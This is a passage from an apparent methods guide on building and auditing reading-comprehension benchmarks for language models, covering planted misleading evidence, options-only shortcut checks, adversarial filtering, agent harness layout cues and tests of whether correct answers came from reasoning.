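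Language models are better at writing the misleading part of a passage than the detail that disproves it. In an early version of this work, published in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *ToM4AI 2025*, models wrote stories that misled readers but seldom gave clues that narrowed down the culprit. When the researchers restarted a story from a late point, the model often chose a different culprit. In the 2026 results, the clues gave a careful reader too little advantage in four of ten stories by GPT-4o and six of ten by Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models may write better mysteries, but a test author who drafts passages with a model should check the disproving detail most carefully. One way is to give several readers the passage without the answer options and ask them what it establishes.

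Scores on published mysteries are weaker evidence about whether a model resists false leads. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked models to name the culprit in mystery novels and short stories that are out of copyright. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), GPT-4o was right for 84% of the stories and did only 1 to 3% worse when the characters were renamed. It may have recognised famous plots rather than followed the clues.

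### Measuring whether the trap worked

A score can drop because the planted conclusion misled the model or because the passage became longer or more complicated. The author can learn more about the cause by counting how often the model chose each wrong option.

Suppose a model gets 60 items wrong on a test of 200 four-option items. Each item has three wrong options, one of them planted as a trap. If the trap had no effect, about a third of the errors, or 20, would fall on the planted option, and random variation would usually keep the number between 13 and 27. If 42 of the 60 errors fall on the planted option, the model has chosen it more than twice as often as expected by chance.

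That count shows that the model favored the planted option, but not that the misleading text was the reason. The model might choose "Buying the Halcyon" because councils often buy things, or because the option is better written than the others. The author therefore needs a control version that removes the misleading evidence but keeps the same correct answer.

For the ferry passage, the simplest control leaves out sentence 1, which contains the engineer's recommendation. Sentences 3 and 5 still establish that the council voted to repair the Petrel. But "The harbour master agreed" would have nothing to refer to, and the name Halcyon would appear only in the options, so a model could reject it just because it isn't in the passage. A better control keeps the name but removes the recommendation to buy the ferry, by replacing the first two sentences with neutral ones of similar length: "An engineer's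 report described the ferries on that coast, among them a new one called the Halcyon. The harbour master read it."

The table shows three invented outcomes for 200 items. Each cell gives the counts of correct answers, choices of the planted option and other errors, in that order.

| Control version | Misleading version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 170, 10, 20 | 140, 42, 18 | The misleading evidence led the model to the planted option |
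| 170, 10, 20 | 140, 20, 40 | The passage became harder, but did not steer the model |
| 140, 42, 18 | 140, 42, 18 | The planted option is attractive without the misleading evidence |

In the first outcome, choices of the planted option rise from 10 to 42 while the other errors stay about the same. The trap therefore caused about 32 additional wrong answers, or 16% of the test. In the second, the score also falls by 30 items, but the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A test author who looked only at the scores could not tell the two outcomes apart.

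Testing the planted inference before building on it also helps. The author can show readers the passage up to the defeating detail (sentences 1 to 4 in the ferry item) and ask them to choose an option. The text doesn't settle the answer at that point, but most readers should lean towards "buying the Halcyon". If they don't, the misleading evidence is too weak, and a model that later answers correctly has not had to give up a false conclusion. These readers correspond to the gullible reader in Wagner and colleagues' scheme, so they should do worse than chance.

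When questions are open-ended, a grader has to sort the wrong answers by hand or with a model, because there are no answer options to count. The grader's list of wrong answers should include the planted conclusion from the start, along with other wordings of it. For example, "a new boat" should be grouped with "buying the Halcyon", even though it doesn't name the ferry.

### Are these trick questions?

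One objection is that a test like this measures suspicion instead of comprehension. Most writers try to help their readers, so a reader who assumes the council followed the engineer's advice is making a sensible guess. A model trained on ordinary text might do well on reports and letters and still fail a test full of deliberate traps.

Ordinary documents often contain conclusions that later text overturns. Meeting minutes may record a proposal and then its rejection, and a medical file may open with a diagnosis that a later test rules out. Bhuiya and colleagues give the example of summarising a debate in which both sides argue plausibly but only one is right. A model that reports the first plausible conclusion would be unreliable in all these cases.

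This reply defends the design in general, but each item also has to be fair. People must be able to answer it correctly when they have the whole text and unlimited time. A hurried reader may fall for the trap, since that is its purpose. An item that misleads patient readers is faulty or too obscure, and the author should rewrite or remove it. A reasonable rule is to keep an item only if at least nine in ten untimed readers choose the correct option.

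Human results for the published tests are mixed by that standard. Bhuiya and colleagues asked five people to answer 49 of their misleading items, each with four or five options. The participants averaged 70.6% correct. Scoring the group's most common answer to each item gives 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the items. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the false paragraphs are not a problem for people, but the 70.6% average makes this uncertain. The participants saw only the relevant lines, which should have made their task easier than the models', and no group answered the same questions without the false paragraphs. Some errors may come from carelessness, and marking an item as contradictory also counted as an error. Five items received this mark from at least two participants, and the researchers found a real contradiction in one of them.

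An item is more likely to feel like a trick when the defeating detail is a single word that readers normally skim. The answer to the hockey question depends on the word "home", and a reader who misses it may still have understood every paragraph. The ferry question also tests attention to detail, but its answer depends on the purpose of the money, which is a main point of the story, so a reader who gets it wrong has misunderstood what happened. Item writers should therefore make the defeating detail plain to anyone who reads it and give it a consequence in the story.

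The last safeguard is to include items in which the natural conclusion is right, such as the version of the ferry passage whose annex offers the Halcyon for sale. If every item contains a trap, the trap becomes a cue, just as bait does. People can also learn to expect traps. Wagner and colleagues found a possible example in "The Man with the Twisted Lip", a Sherlock Holmes story on which their simulated gullible reader did better than people. They suggest that the human readers expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect.

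## Checking the finished test for remaining shortcuts

Authors look for the cues they already know about, so even a careful draft can contain others. An audit is cheapest in this order:

1. Run cue-only rules, which need only a short program.
2. Run partial-input tests, in which a model sees only part of each item.
3. Have people answer the items, some against the clock and some with unlimited time.
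4. Repair or drop the items that fail, and repeat the first three steps on whatever has changed.

### Cue-only rules

The test's author should list the shortcut rules to try before looking at any results. Besides the rules for tone and position, the list for a multiple-choice reading test should include at least choosing the longest option, choosing the option with (or without) a negation, and choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage. In *QuALITY* (2021), Pang, Parrish and colleagues tried the word-sharing rule on their benchmark of four-option questions about long articles and stories. It was right 26.6% of the time, against 25% for chance, which is about the score you would get by knowing 2% of the answers and guessing the rest.

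On a small test, a guessing rule can beat chance by luck. With 200 four-option items, where chance is 25%, a rule with no real link to the correct answers will score above 31% about once in 40 tries. An author who tries 20 such rules, each independent of the others, therefore has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Retesting a suspicious rule on items that played no part in finding it helps to show whether the cue is real.

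Single rules also miss cues that work only in combination, but a small model trained on the answer options alone can find them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) applies this method to the second version of *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It reports that a model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer 83% of the items correctly without seeing the questions. The method needs many items to train on, so it suits large benchmarks better than a test of 200 items.

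### Withholding part of each item

Kaushik and Lipton retrained their models on corrupted data, but a test author can now prompt a strong model with part of the item removed instead. Three versions of this check are worth running.

| What the model sees | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|
| Options only | The correct options differ from the wrong ones in content or style |
| Question and options | The model knows the answer or can guess it from general expectations |
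| Passage and options | The wrong options don't fit the passage, or the model can work out the question |

For open-ended questions, only the version without the passage is useful.

The prompt should explain that part of the item is missing and ask for an answer anyway. Otherwise the model may refuse, which would count as a wrong answer and make the test seem to have fewer shortcuts than it does. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, told their models to use "any strategy necessary". They warn that a better prompt might raise the scores further, so a low score can't prove that the options are free of cues.

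### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 four-option items, and a model that sees only the options gets 74 right, or 37%. Guessing would get 50 right on average, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. The result is 3.9 standard errors above chance, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

To estimate how many items have a problem, let *g* be the share of items whose options give away the answer, and assume that the model guesses on the rest:

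*g* + (1 − *g*)/4 = 0.37, so *g* = 0.12/0.75 = 0.16

About 32 items give away their answers, and the model guessed another 42 correctly from the remaining 168. The estimate is rough because sampling error alone gives a range of about 7% to 25% for *g*, the share of items that give away their answers. The model may also do worse than chance on the remaining items if the test contains planted wrong options that attract it even without the passage. If its accuracy on those items were 20%, *g* would be 21%.

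The calculation doesn't identify the 32 items, since more than half of the 74 correct answers were lucky guesses. The author can ask the model each question again with the options in each of the four rotated orders. A model that guessed blindly would get all four right on only one item in 256. But a model may consistently prefer one kind of option, such as the most precise number, and pick it in every order whether or not it is correct. Using several models from different developers reduces this problem. The items to inspect first are those that most of the models answer correctly in every order.

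### How models answer from the options alone

Current models can often pick the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks of school, college and graduate questions, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a grade-school science benchmark.

Extra reasoning helped little when models saw only the answer options. Letting them reason first significantly improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when they saw the complete item. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort made its reasoning much longer but its scores only slightly better. A test author can therefore run a first check without long reasoning.

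The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations on ARC and classified the strategies they described. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements ("Spiders eat insects, not grass"), noticed what several options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where it chose the correct option and 9% of cases where it chose a wrong one.

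Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that choosing the right answer from the options alone isn't always a flaw, because a model that reconstructs a science question and answers it has used its knowledge of science. The rates at which the guessed questions matched the real ones are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A model that picks the right option for a bad reason can still generate a question that the option answers, and that question will often resemble the real one. The match may therefore be partly a result of choosing correctly rather than the cause. The researchers also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, though none of the guesses repeated a question exactly.

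### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. In its example, the answer options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might instead notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question.

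BenchMarker separates the two as follows:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question.
2. A judging model compares the guessed question with the real one.
3. The tool flags the item as a harmful shortcut if the models chose the right option but guessed a different question, with a majority vote among the three.

On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the sampled items correctly from the options, but the tool flagged only 6%. GPT-5, used as the judge, agreed with human labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a judge that never flagged anything.

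The 6% figure is probably too low. Because the models answer before they guess the question, they can produce a question that fits an answer they chose for another reason. BenchMarker's separate check for leaked items found 47% of the TruthfulQA sample online, so a model may have memorized some questions instead of inferring them. The small model that learned to answer TruthfulQA's second version from the options must have found some regularity in them, whether or not the larger models used it.

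The 12 benchmarks that Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues audited mostly test knowledge and common sense, so a model's success is harmless if it infers the question from the options and answers from memory, because it is using the ability under test. In a reading test, a model that does this has skipped the passage, so the item has failed even if the guessed question is perfect. The guess is still useful for choosing a repair. If it matches the real question, the item's author needs an answer that general knowledge doesn't suggest. If it doesn't match, the author needs to rewrite the options.

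BenchMarker's rule works better for the version that withholds only the question. The four options "buying the Halcyon", "repairing the Halcyon", "buying the Petrel" and "repairing the Petrel" make it fairly obvious that the question is about what the council funded. A model that infers this and then connects sentences 3 and 5 has read the passage. If a model picks the right option but guesses that the question was about the noisiest boat, the item should be reviewed.

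### Readers with and without a time limit

Partial-input tests can't detect an item that a reader can answer by skimming, because the whole item is available to someone who skims. Pang and colleagues tested for this with people. Each QuALITY question went to two groups:

- Five *timed* readers saw the question and options first. They then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, which averages about 5,000 tokens, and five more seconds to choose.
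- Three to five *untimed* readers read the whole text and answered. They also judged whether the question had exactly one best answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was the most tempting.

Pang and colleagues kept a question in the benchmark only if a majority of untimed readers agreed on the answer and a majority found the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. If most timed readers got a question wrong, it joined the hard subset, which contains half of the benchmark, and its writer earned a bonus.

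New readers with unlimited time later answered a sample of the questions. Their majority answer was correct for 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Most of the hard questions are therefore fair, although the gap suggests that some are difficult for other reasons. They were slightly less likely to call a hard question unambiguous (92.8%, compared with 95.1% for easy questions).

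A question that resists skimming may still depend on only part of the text, and a model may still guess the answer without reading it. Readers thought that a hard question needed at least a third of the text 26.1% of the time, compared with 21.7% for an easy one. The best model tested without the text, which Pang and colleagues had trained on reading questions, scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the hard subset. By the formula in the worked example, the question and options alone were enough to answer about 18% of the hard items. The best model with extracts from the text scored only 55.4% overall. These models date from 2021, but the results show why an audit needs both timed readers and partial-input tests.

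The time limit has to suit the length of the text. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 160 words in 40 seconds, which is a small part of a QuALITY article but more than twice the length of the ferry passage. For short passages, the author can skip the timed group and rely on untimed readers.

### Repairing an item

Some shortcuts can be removed by changing a single answer option. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct. The model then chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and was wrong.

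The repair follows a standard rule of exam writing, that all the options should have similar content. But one option in the new version still stands out, and it is now a wrong one. If an author repaired every item like this, avoiding the odd option would become a useful rule, just as avoiding praise was in the tone example. Replacing the bottle as well would be safer, so that no option stands out.

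Revising a test can introduce new faults. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues examined MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of the MMLU exam benchmark with extra wrong options written by a language model. They found implausible wrong options in 17% of items, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, up from 10%. In one item about how much an element's atomic number changes, the correct answer is "zero", but one of the added "wrong" options is "does not change", so a model can lose points without having misunderstood anything.

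Asking a model to make the repairs is also risky because it can introduce new errors. Three models rewrote TruthfulQA items using a list of each item's writing errors, judged against 19 rules that teachers use. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had an error that the original lacked. An author can use a model to suggest new options, but each repaired item needs the whole audit again, including the check with untimed readers.

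If a repair would change what an item measures, it is better to drop the item. The author should then check that the remaining items still cover the required facts and inferences and are still balanced for tone and position.

Results from many models can also reveal items that need review. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, uses the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A test author with results from only a few models can instead look for items that the weaker models answer correctly and the stronger ones miss. Such an item may have a wrong answer key, or a cue that happens to help the weaker models.

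### Letting a model choose what to drop

*Adversarial filtering* means dropping the items that a chosen model, called the adversary, can solve. The best-known method, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a benchmark of puzzles about what a word refers to. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe how it works:

1. Train a language model on a small sample of the items and set that sample aside. Use the trained model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
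2. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a very simple classifier on one part and have it predict the answers in the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of those predictions that were right.
4. Remove the most predictable items above a set threshold, and repeat until few items exceed it.

If a simple classifier can predict an item's answer from patterns in the other items, that item probably contains a cue. Unlike cue-only rules, this check doesn't require anyone to think of the cue beforehand.

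Le Bras and colleagues applied this filtering to SNLI, a benchmark in which the test-taker decides whether one sentence follows from another. The best model's accuracy fell from 92% to about 62%, while human accuracy stayed high. They also trained one model on the filtered items and another on the full set, which was three times as large. They then trained both models further on a second benchmark, which people had written to fool models. On that benchmark's first round, the model trained on the filtered items scored 65.1% and the other scored 58.5%. This suggests that the other model had learned misleading patterns from many of the removed items, although the gap was much smaller in later rounds.

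#### The objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items that a current model fails doesn't necessarily produce a good test. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 200 items, with no overlap. If the test's author keeps only the items that model A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, although they were equally good on the full test. A developer could therefore do well by building a model that makes different mistakes from A's, even if it makes just as many. Filtering can also remove every item that tests a skill the model used for filtering has already mastered, even if the task requires that skill.

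Dropping every item that a model answers correctly can also raise the share of faulty items. Suppose 10 of the 200 items have a wrong answer key. A model that understands the text matches the key on 90% of the sound items but only 20% of the faulty ones. Dropping the items where it matches the key leaves 19 sound items and 8 faulty ones, so the share of faulty items rises from 5% to about 30%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found evidence of both problems. They filtered four benchmarks with 18 adversaries. Stronger adversaries left items on which human annotators had agreed less often, though the researchers couldn't tell whether those items were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult. The models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary. When a model served as its own adversary, it almost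 always fell in the ranking, usually by several places.

They found similar signs in benchmarks that people had written against a model. In *adversarial question writing*, writers see whether the model answers correctly and try to produce items that it gets wrong. On ANLI, a three-choice benchmark of this kind, most models scored at about chance in the last two rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance. Pang and colleagues avoided this by having QuALITY's writers try to write questions that people in a hurry would get wrong. The models of the time were also too weak on long texts to give the writers useful feedback.

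#### The reply

The argument for filtering is that it makes a test harder for nearly every model, not only the adversary, and Phang and colleagues confirmed this. When they filtered MNLI, a benchmark similar to SNLI, with their strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, although most had scored between 80% and 90% before. They point out that rankings become less stable when models are close to guessing. They advise testing a wide range of models and not judging the filtered test's difficulty by the adversary's score. Items that divide annotators can also be worth keeping if the scoring reflects the disagreement instead of treating the majority answer as the only correct one.

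This answers only part of the objection, because a test can be harder for everyone and still contain too many faulty items. Filtering also becomes outdated. HellaSwag, which asks the test-taker to choose the best continuation of a short description, was filtered against the models of 2019, yet BenchMarker flagged 31% of its items as having harmful shortcuts. That figure may be too high, because the "question" in HellaSwag is the start of a description, which is hard to guess from the possible endings.

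For a reading test, it is better to filter items by running a model on partial input than on the complete item. A model that solves the complete item may have understood it, so dropping the item for that reason could remove what the test should measure. A correct answer without the passage suggests that the item is faulty or that the model guessed.

Even then, the author shouldn't automatically drop every item the model solved. In the worked example, that would remove 42 items that the model had solved only by guessing. The model's choice would also be wrong on all 126 remaining items, so a second model could raise its score by avoiding that choice. A fresh model should therefore do the final check.

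### When the model searches files itself

Some tests give the model a folder of documents, with tools to search and open them, instead of a passage. A model that works this way is called an *agent*, and the program that runs it, which contains its instructions and search rules, is called its *harness*. In these tests, file names, folders and the order of search results can become surface cues.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, built a test called Syn-Ledger to measure this. Each of its 320 tasks is a sum that requires figures from two of 12 ledger files. Five features of the layout hint at which two:

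| Feature | More common for the right files | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Short and early in the alphabet | Long and late in the alphabet |
| Folder | Near the top | Deeper down |
| Search rank | Early in the results | Later |
| Place of the figures in the file | In the part that opens first | Further on |
| Format | A standard table | Another format with the same content |

In the original layout, seven-eighths of the files with evidence have the common version of each feature, such as a short name, compared with half of the other files. A file with a short name therefore contains evidence 26% of the time, and a file with a long name only 5% of the time.

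Zhu and colleagues neutralised the cues by rearranging the layout without changing the questions, figures or answers. In every task, one evidence file shares its layout with five irrelevant files, while the other evidence file and the other five irrelevant files have the opposite of each feature. Across the tasks, the evidence files cycle through all 32 combinations of features, so no feature or combination identifies the evidence files. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 208 tasks for the same model with four harnesses.

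| Harness | Original layout | Balanced layout |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 81.9 | 15.2 |
| HarnessEvolve (improved on the original layout) | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| Selected for its score on the balanced layout | 83.0 | 32.7 |
| CHASE (the researchers' own method) | 87.2 | 38.3 |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points over the initial version in the original layout but kept only 3.0 of them in the balanced one. New tasks with the same layout would not have revealed this loss. CHASE did better because one model kept proposing changes to the layout while another improved the harness, and CHASE rejected versions that lost too much of their advantage under those changes.

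The fall from 81.9% to 15.2% reflects both the loss of a cue and the extra work of finding the evidence. The agent may make at most 12 tool calls, and balancing the layout moves some evidence further down the search results or into a part of the file that takes another call to open. Even an agent that never relied on the layout therefore needs more calls to find it. An author who wants to separate these effects can balance the file names and formats first, since that adds no calls, and raise the limit on tool calls before balancing the other features.

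Effects on real documents seem smaller. On OfficeQA, which uses US Treasury bulletins, Zhu and colleagues changed only how the search tool labelled its results. The initial harness's score fell from 68.0% to 64.5%, a drop that could be due to chance with 76 questions.

Some layout features are legitimate clues. If the ferry story were a folder of harbour records, an agent that read about the annex and then opened a file called "annex" would be following the evidence, but a file called "petrel-repairs-approved" would give away the answer. The author should keep names that an ordinary reader would use to find a document, and should balance features unrelated to the content.

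### Signs that an audit has failed

Some results that look reassuring should make the author check again.

- **The options-only score is exactly at chance on a small test.** With 200 items, a score of 25% is still compatible with about 8% of the items giving away their answers.
- **The options-only score is far below chance.** The author has probably filtered the items with the same model, or the planted wrong options stand out even without the passage.
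- **The checking model is weaker than the models that will take the test.** A stronger model may find cues that it missed, so the partial-input tests need repeating when better models come out.
- **Timed readers do as well as untimed ones on a long text.** People can find the answers by skimming, and a search program probably can too.
- **Untimed readers do worse after the repairs.** The items may have become ambiguous, in which case a lower model score is no evidence that a shortcut has gone.
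- **A model's mistakes fall mostly on items that untimed readers dispute.** The test is then measuring agreement with its answer key, and the author should settle those items before comparing any models.

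## Judging whether correct answers came from reasoning

When a model does well on an audited test, the test's author could mean any of three things by saying that the test works, each requiring more evidence than the last. The table applies all three to the ferry item.

| Claim | Meaning for the ferry item | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut claim | A known shortcut, such as choosing the criticised ferry, no longer works | Cue-only rules score at chance across the test, and the model does equally well whether the cue points to the right option or a wrong one |
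| Evidence claim | Nobody can settle the answer without both sentence 3 and sentence 5 | Leave-one-out tests with people and strong models, who then do no better than guessing among the remaining possibilities |
| Inference claim | The model answered by connecting the vote with the annex | Changes of fact that should change the answer, questions about each step, and the model's written reasoning |

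An author can largely establish the shortcut and evidence claims by testing the items, but no test of the items can settle the inference claim, because it is about a particular model. In the original ferry passage, the evidence claim is true because a reader needs both sentences, but the inference claim is false for a system that gets from one sentence to the other by matching words.

In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) propose a standard for judging whether a system reached its answers by inference. The system must answer correctly, rely mainly on information that a competent reader would also find relevant, and keep doing so when the texts change in ways that wouldn't trouble such a reader. One of their tests changes a single word of the question. A model that correctly names which of two films came out earlier should name the other film when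 "earlier" is changed to "later". They concluded that the larger of the five models they tested, all from BERT's generation, relied more on the relevant words in such comparisons, but had still learned particular word patterns rather than how to compare.

### What a change in score can show

If a model answers by connecting facts in the passage, rewording the passage shouldn't change its answer. A drop in its score therefore reveals a weakness, as long as people still do as well on the reworded version. A stable score is much weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model may be using a shortcut that still works after the rewording.

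Suppose a model always picks the ferry named last. It answers "Petrel", and keeps giving that answer however the author rewrites the adjectives. It also passes when the annex names the Halcyon instead, because the Halcyon is then the last ferry named. To catch it, the author has to mention the other ferry after the annex, for example by adding "The Halcyon's builders were disappointed" to the original passage.

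A stable score is good evidence of reasoning only if a model using a shortcut would probably have failed. Suppose a test author thinks a model is equally likely to be reasoning or using a shortcut, and that a reasoning model passes a check 95% of the time. If a model using the shortcut would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability of reasoning from 50% to only 51%, while a failure lowers it to 33%. If a model using the shortcut would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 90%.

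Wikipedia's edit history contains rewordings that were not written to mislead models. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced the passages of nine benchmarks with edited versions and kept questions whose answers still appeared in the text. On SQuAD, none of 16 models from BERT's generation lost more than about 1.5% of its F1 score. Some edits turned right answers into wrong ones and others did the reverse, which these small average changes don't show.

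Wu and colleagues then collected SQuAD questions on which the edits had misled the older models. They did not use GPT-4o to select the questions, but its accuracy on 234 of them fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. Some of that drop may come from faulty items, since human judges found that people could still get the right answer from only 86% of the edited passages in a similar sample.

The losses were larger on DROP, where thirteen openly available models lost an average of 22% of their accuracy, compared with 5% on HotpotQA. But the models may have seen the original passages in training. Editing a number can also change the correct answer to a DROP question while the old answer still appears elsewhere in the passage, and the human check covered only SQuAD. An author who rewords a passage should therefore have people answer the new version as well.

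### Requiring every version to be right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) extends paired scoring to sets of four versions and repeated attempts. The benchmark has 544 short tasks that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families. Each family has an original task and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout without changing the logic. A model attempts every task six times.

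The strictest score is the probability that four attempts at each of the four versions, 16 in all, are correct. If a model gets a version right in *c* of six attempts, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This gives 1 for six correct attempts, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of the results for its four versions, so a single mistake in 24 attempts cuts it from 1 to 1/3. The table shows the averages for the top five models and one other.

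| Model | One attempt correct (%) | All 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on single attempts, but average 85.8% when a task counts only if the model gets every version right every time. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from tasks it sometimes got right.

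Failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a family, it usually failed just one of the four versions. This suggests that the models could do most of these tasks but made mistakes over particular details. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although reviewers had judged all four sound. Versions that look equivalent to an author may differ in difficulty, and only results from several models will show the difference.

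Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the scores are weak evidence about reading. By the strictest measure, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on families without images and between 64% and 89% on families with them. The more relevant errors here are the roughly 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

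The tasks are also not a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed at least once. People answered only the original tasks, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time. Someone with a 90.8% chance of answering each of four versions correctly would get all four right about 68% of the time. The best models may therefore be more consistent than people on these tasks, but the study did not test people on all four versions.

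### Asking about each step

A more direct way to test whether a model inferred its answer is to ask it about the steps. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two parts to see whether systems that answered the whole question could also answer its parts. One model correctly answered 1999 when asked what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. But when asked which film it was, the model answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year near the band's name.

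Tang and colleagues tested three systems, all now obsolete. When answers had to match the expected wording exactly, the systems failed at least one sub-question for 50% to 60% of the questions they had answered correctly. Under the paper's more lenient scoring, the range was 38% to 49%.

Skipping a step can't explain some of these failures. The second sub-question names the film and has the same answer as the whole question, so it should be easier than the whole question. But under the lenient scoring, the systems got it wrong for 14% to 26% of the questions they had answered correctly. They had learned from long questions, so the shorter ones may have been unfamiliar. A wrong answer to the first sub-question is better evidence of a shortcut, because that is the step a model would skip.

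More recent tests apply the same method to newer models or longer chains. GPT-4 still answered some of CofCA's questions correctly while getting their sub-questions wrong, though less often than GPT-3.5 did. *Omanic* (2026) provides more than 11,000 four-hop questions, each with its four sub-questions and intermediate answers, so testers can find the hop where a model's reasoning fails.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, ask the model to identify the supporting sentences as well as the answer. In their example passage, one sentence says that Thomas Nabbes wrote the play *Hannibal and Scipio*, and another says that Thomas attended Exeter College. A model asked where the play's author studied could find the answer by matching the word "educated", without identifying the author. The four models they tested sometimes reached correct answers through a faulty process. On questions that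 needed several sentences, all four did much better when the process was right. This doesn't show that finding the sentences caused the better answers, since an easy passage would help with both.

A model can also use a sentence without listing it as evidence. In the Sadness example from Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4o's explanation drew on the sentence it had left out of its evidence. When a model's list is incomplete, a leave-one-out test is therefore worth running on the item to show whether the answer depends on the unlisted sentence.

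### Asking why an option is right or wrong

Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, test whether models understand the reasons behind an answer. They took 943 four-option questions from ReClor, a benchmark of questions from graduate admission exams, and paid people to explain why each option was right or wrong. They then used these explanations as the answer options for 3,003 sub-questions.

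In one passage, Trisha wants families to return to traditional values, and Jerod thinks modern families are good enough. The main question asks what they disagree about, and the correct answer is whether the family is adequate as it is. A sub-question asks why the answer "no longer traditional" is wrong, which is because both accept that families have changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models saw five worked examples of main questions. In the last column, a model gets credit only if it answers the main question and all its sub-questions correctly.

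| | Main question | Why the right option is right | Why a wrong option is wrong | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.3 | 90.0 | 49.4 | 17.7 |
| InstructGPT | 71.8 | 88.4 | 57.1 | 18.2 |
| People (majority of three) | 91.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 52.9 |

The models often chose the right option but could not explain why another was wrong. On the main questions it answered correctly, Llama 2 70B explained only 50.5% of the wrong options. The negative wording of the sub-questions doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a further experiment, InstructGPT had to match each option directly with its explanation, and it did so for 89.7% of right options but only 31.5% of wrong ones.

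The last column adds less information than it appears to, because accuracy on the main questions and sub-questions nearly predicts it. InstructGPT answered 65.3% of all the sub-questions correctly, and each main question has 3.18 of them on average. If its errors were unrelated, it would answer a main question and all its sub-questions correctly about 0.718 × 0.653<sup>3.18</sup> = 19% of the time, very close to the 18.2% it scored. For people, the same calculation gives 50%, and they scored 52.9%. For both, a correct main answer was hardly any sign that the sub-question answers would be correct too.

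Models can also use a shortcut on the sub-questions. When Kawabata and Sugawara removed the passage and gave no worked examples, InstructGPT's accuracy fell from 64% to 41% on the main questions but only from 63% to 59% on the sub-questions. On sub-questions about why the right option was correct, it still scored 86%. One likely cause is that only one of the four explanations supports an option, while the other three reject one. High scores for explaining right answers are therefore poor evidence of reading, and sub-questions need the same partial-input tests as the main questions.

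Even a sound sub-question about a wrong option doesn't fully test how the model chose the right one. A reader who sees that the council funded repairs to the Petrel can choose the right option without working out why "buying the Petrel" is wrong. If the author wants to test the difference between funding repairs and buying, it should have its own item.

### What written reasoning adds

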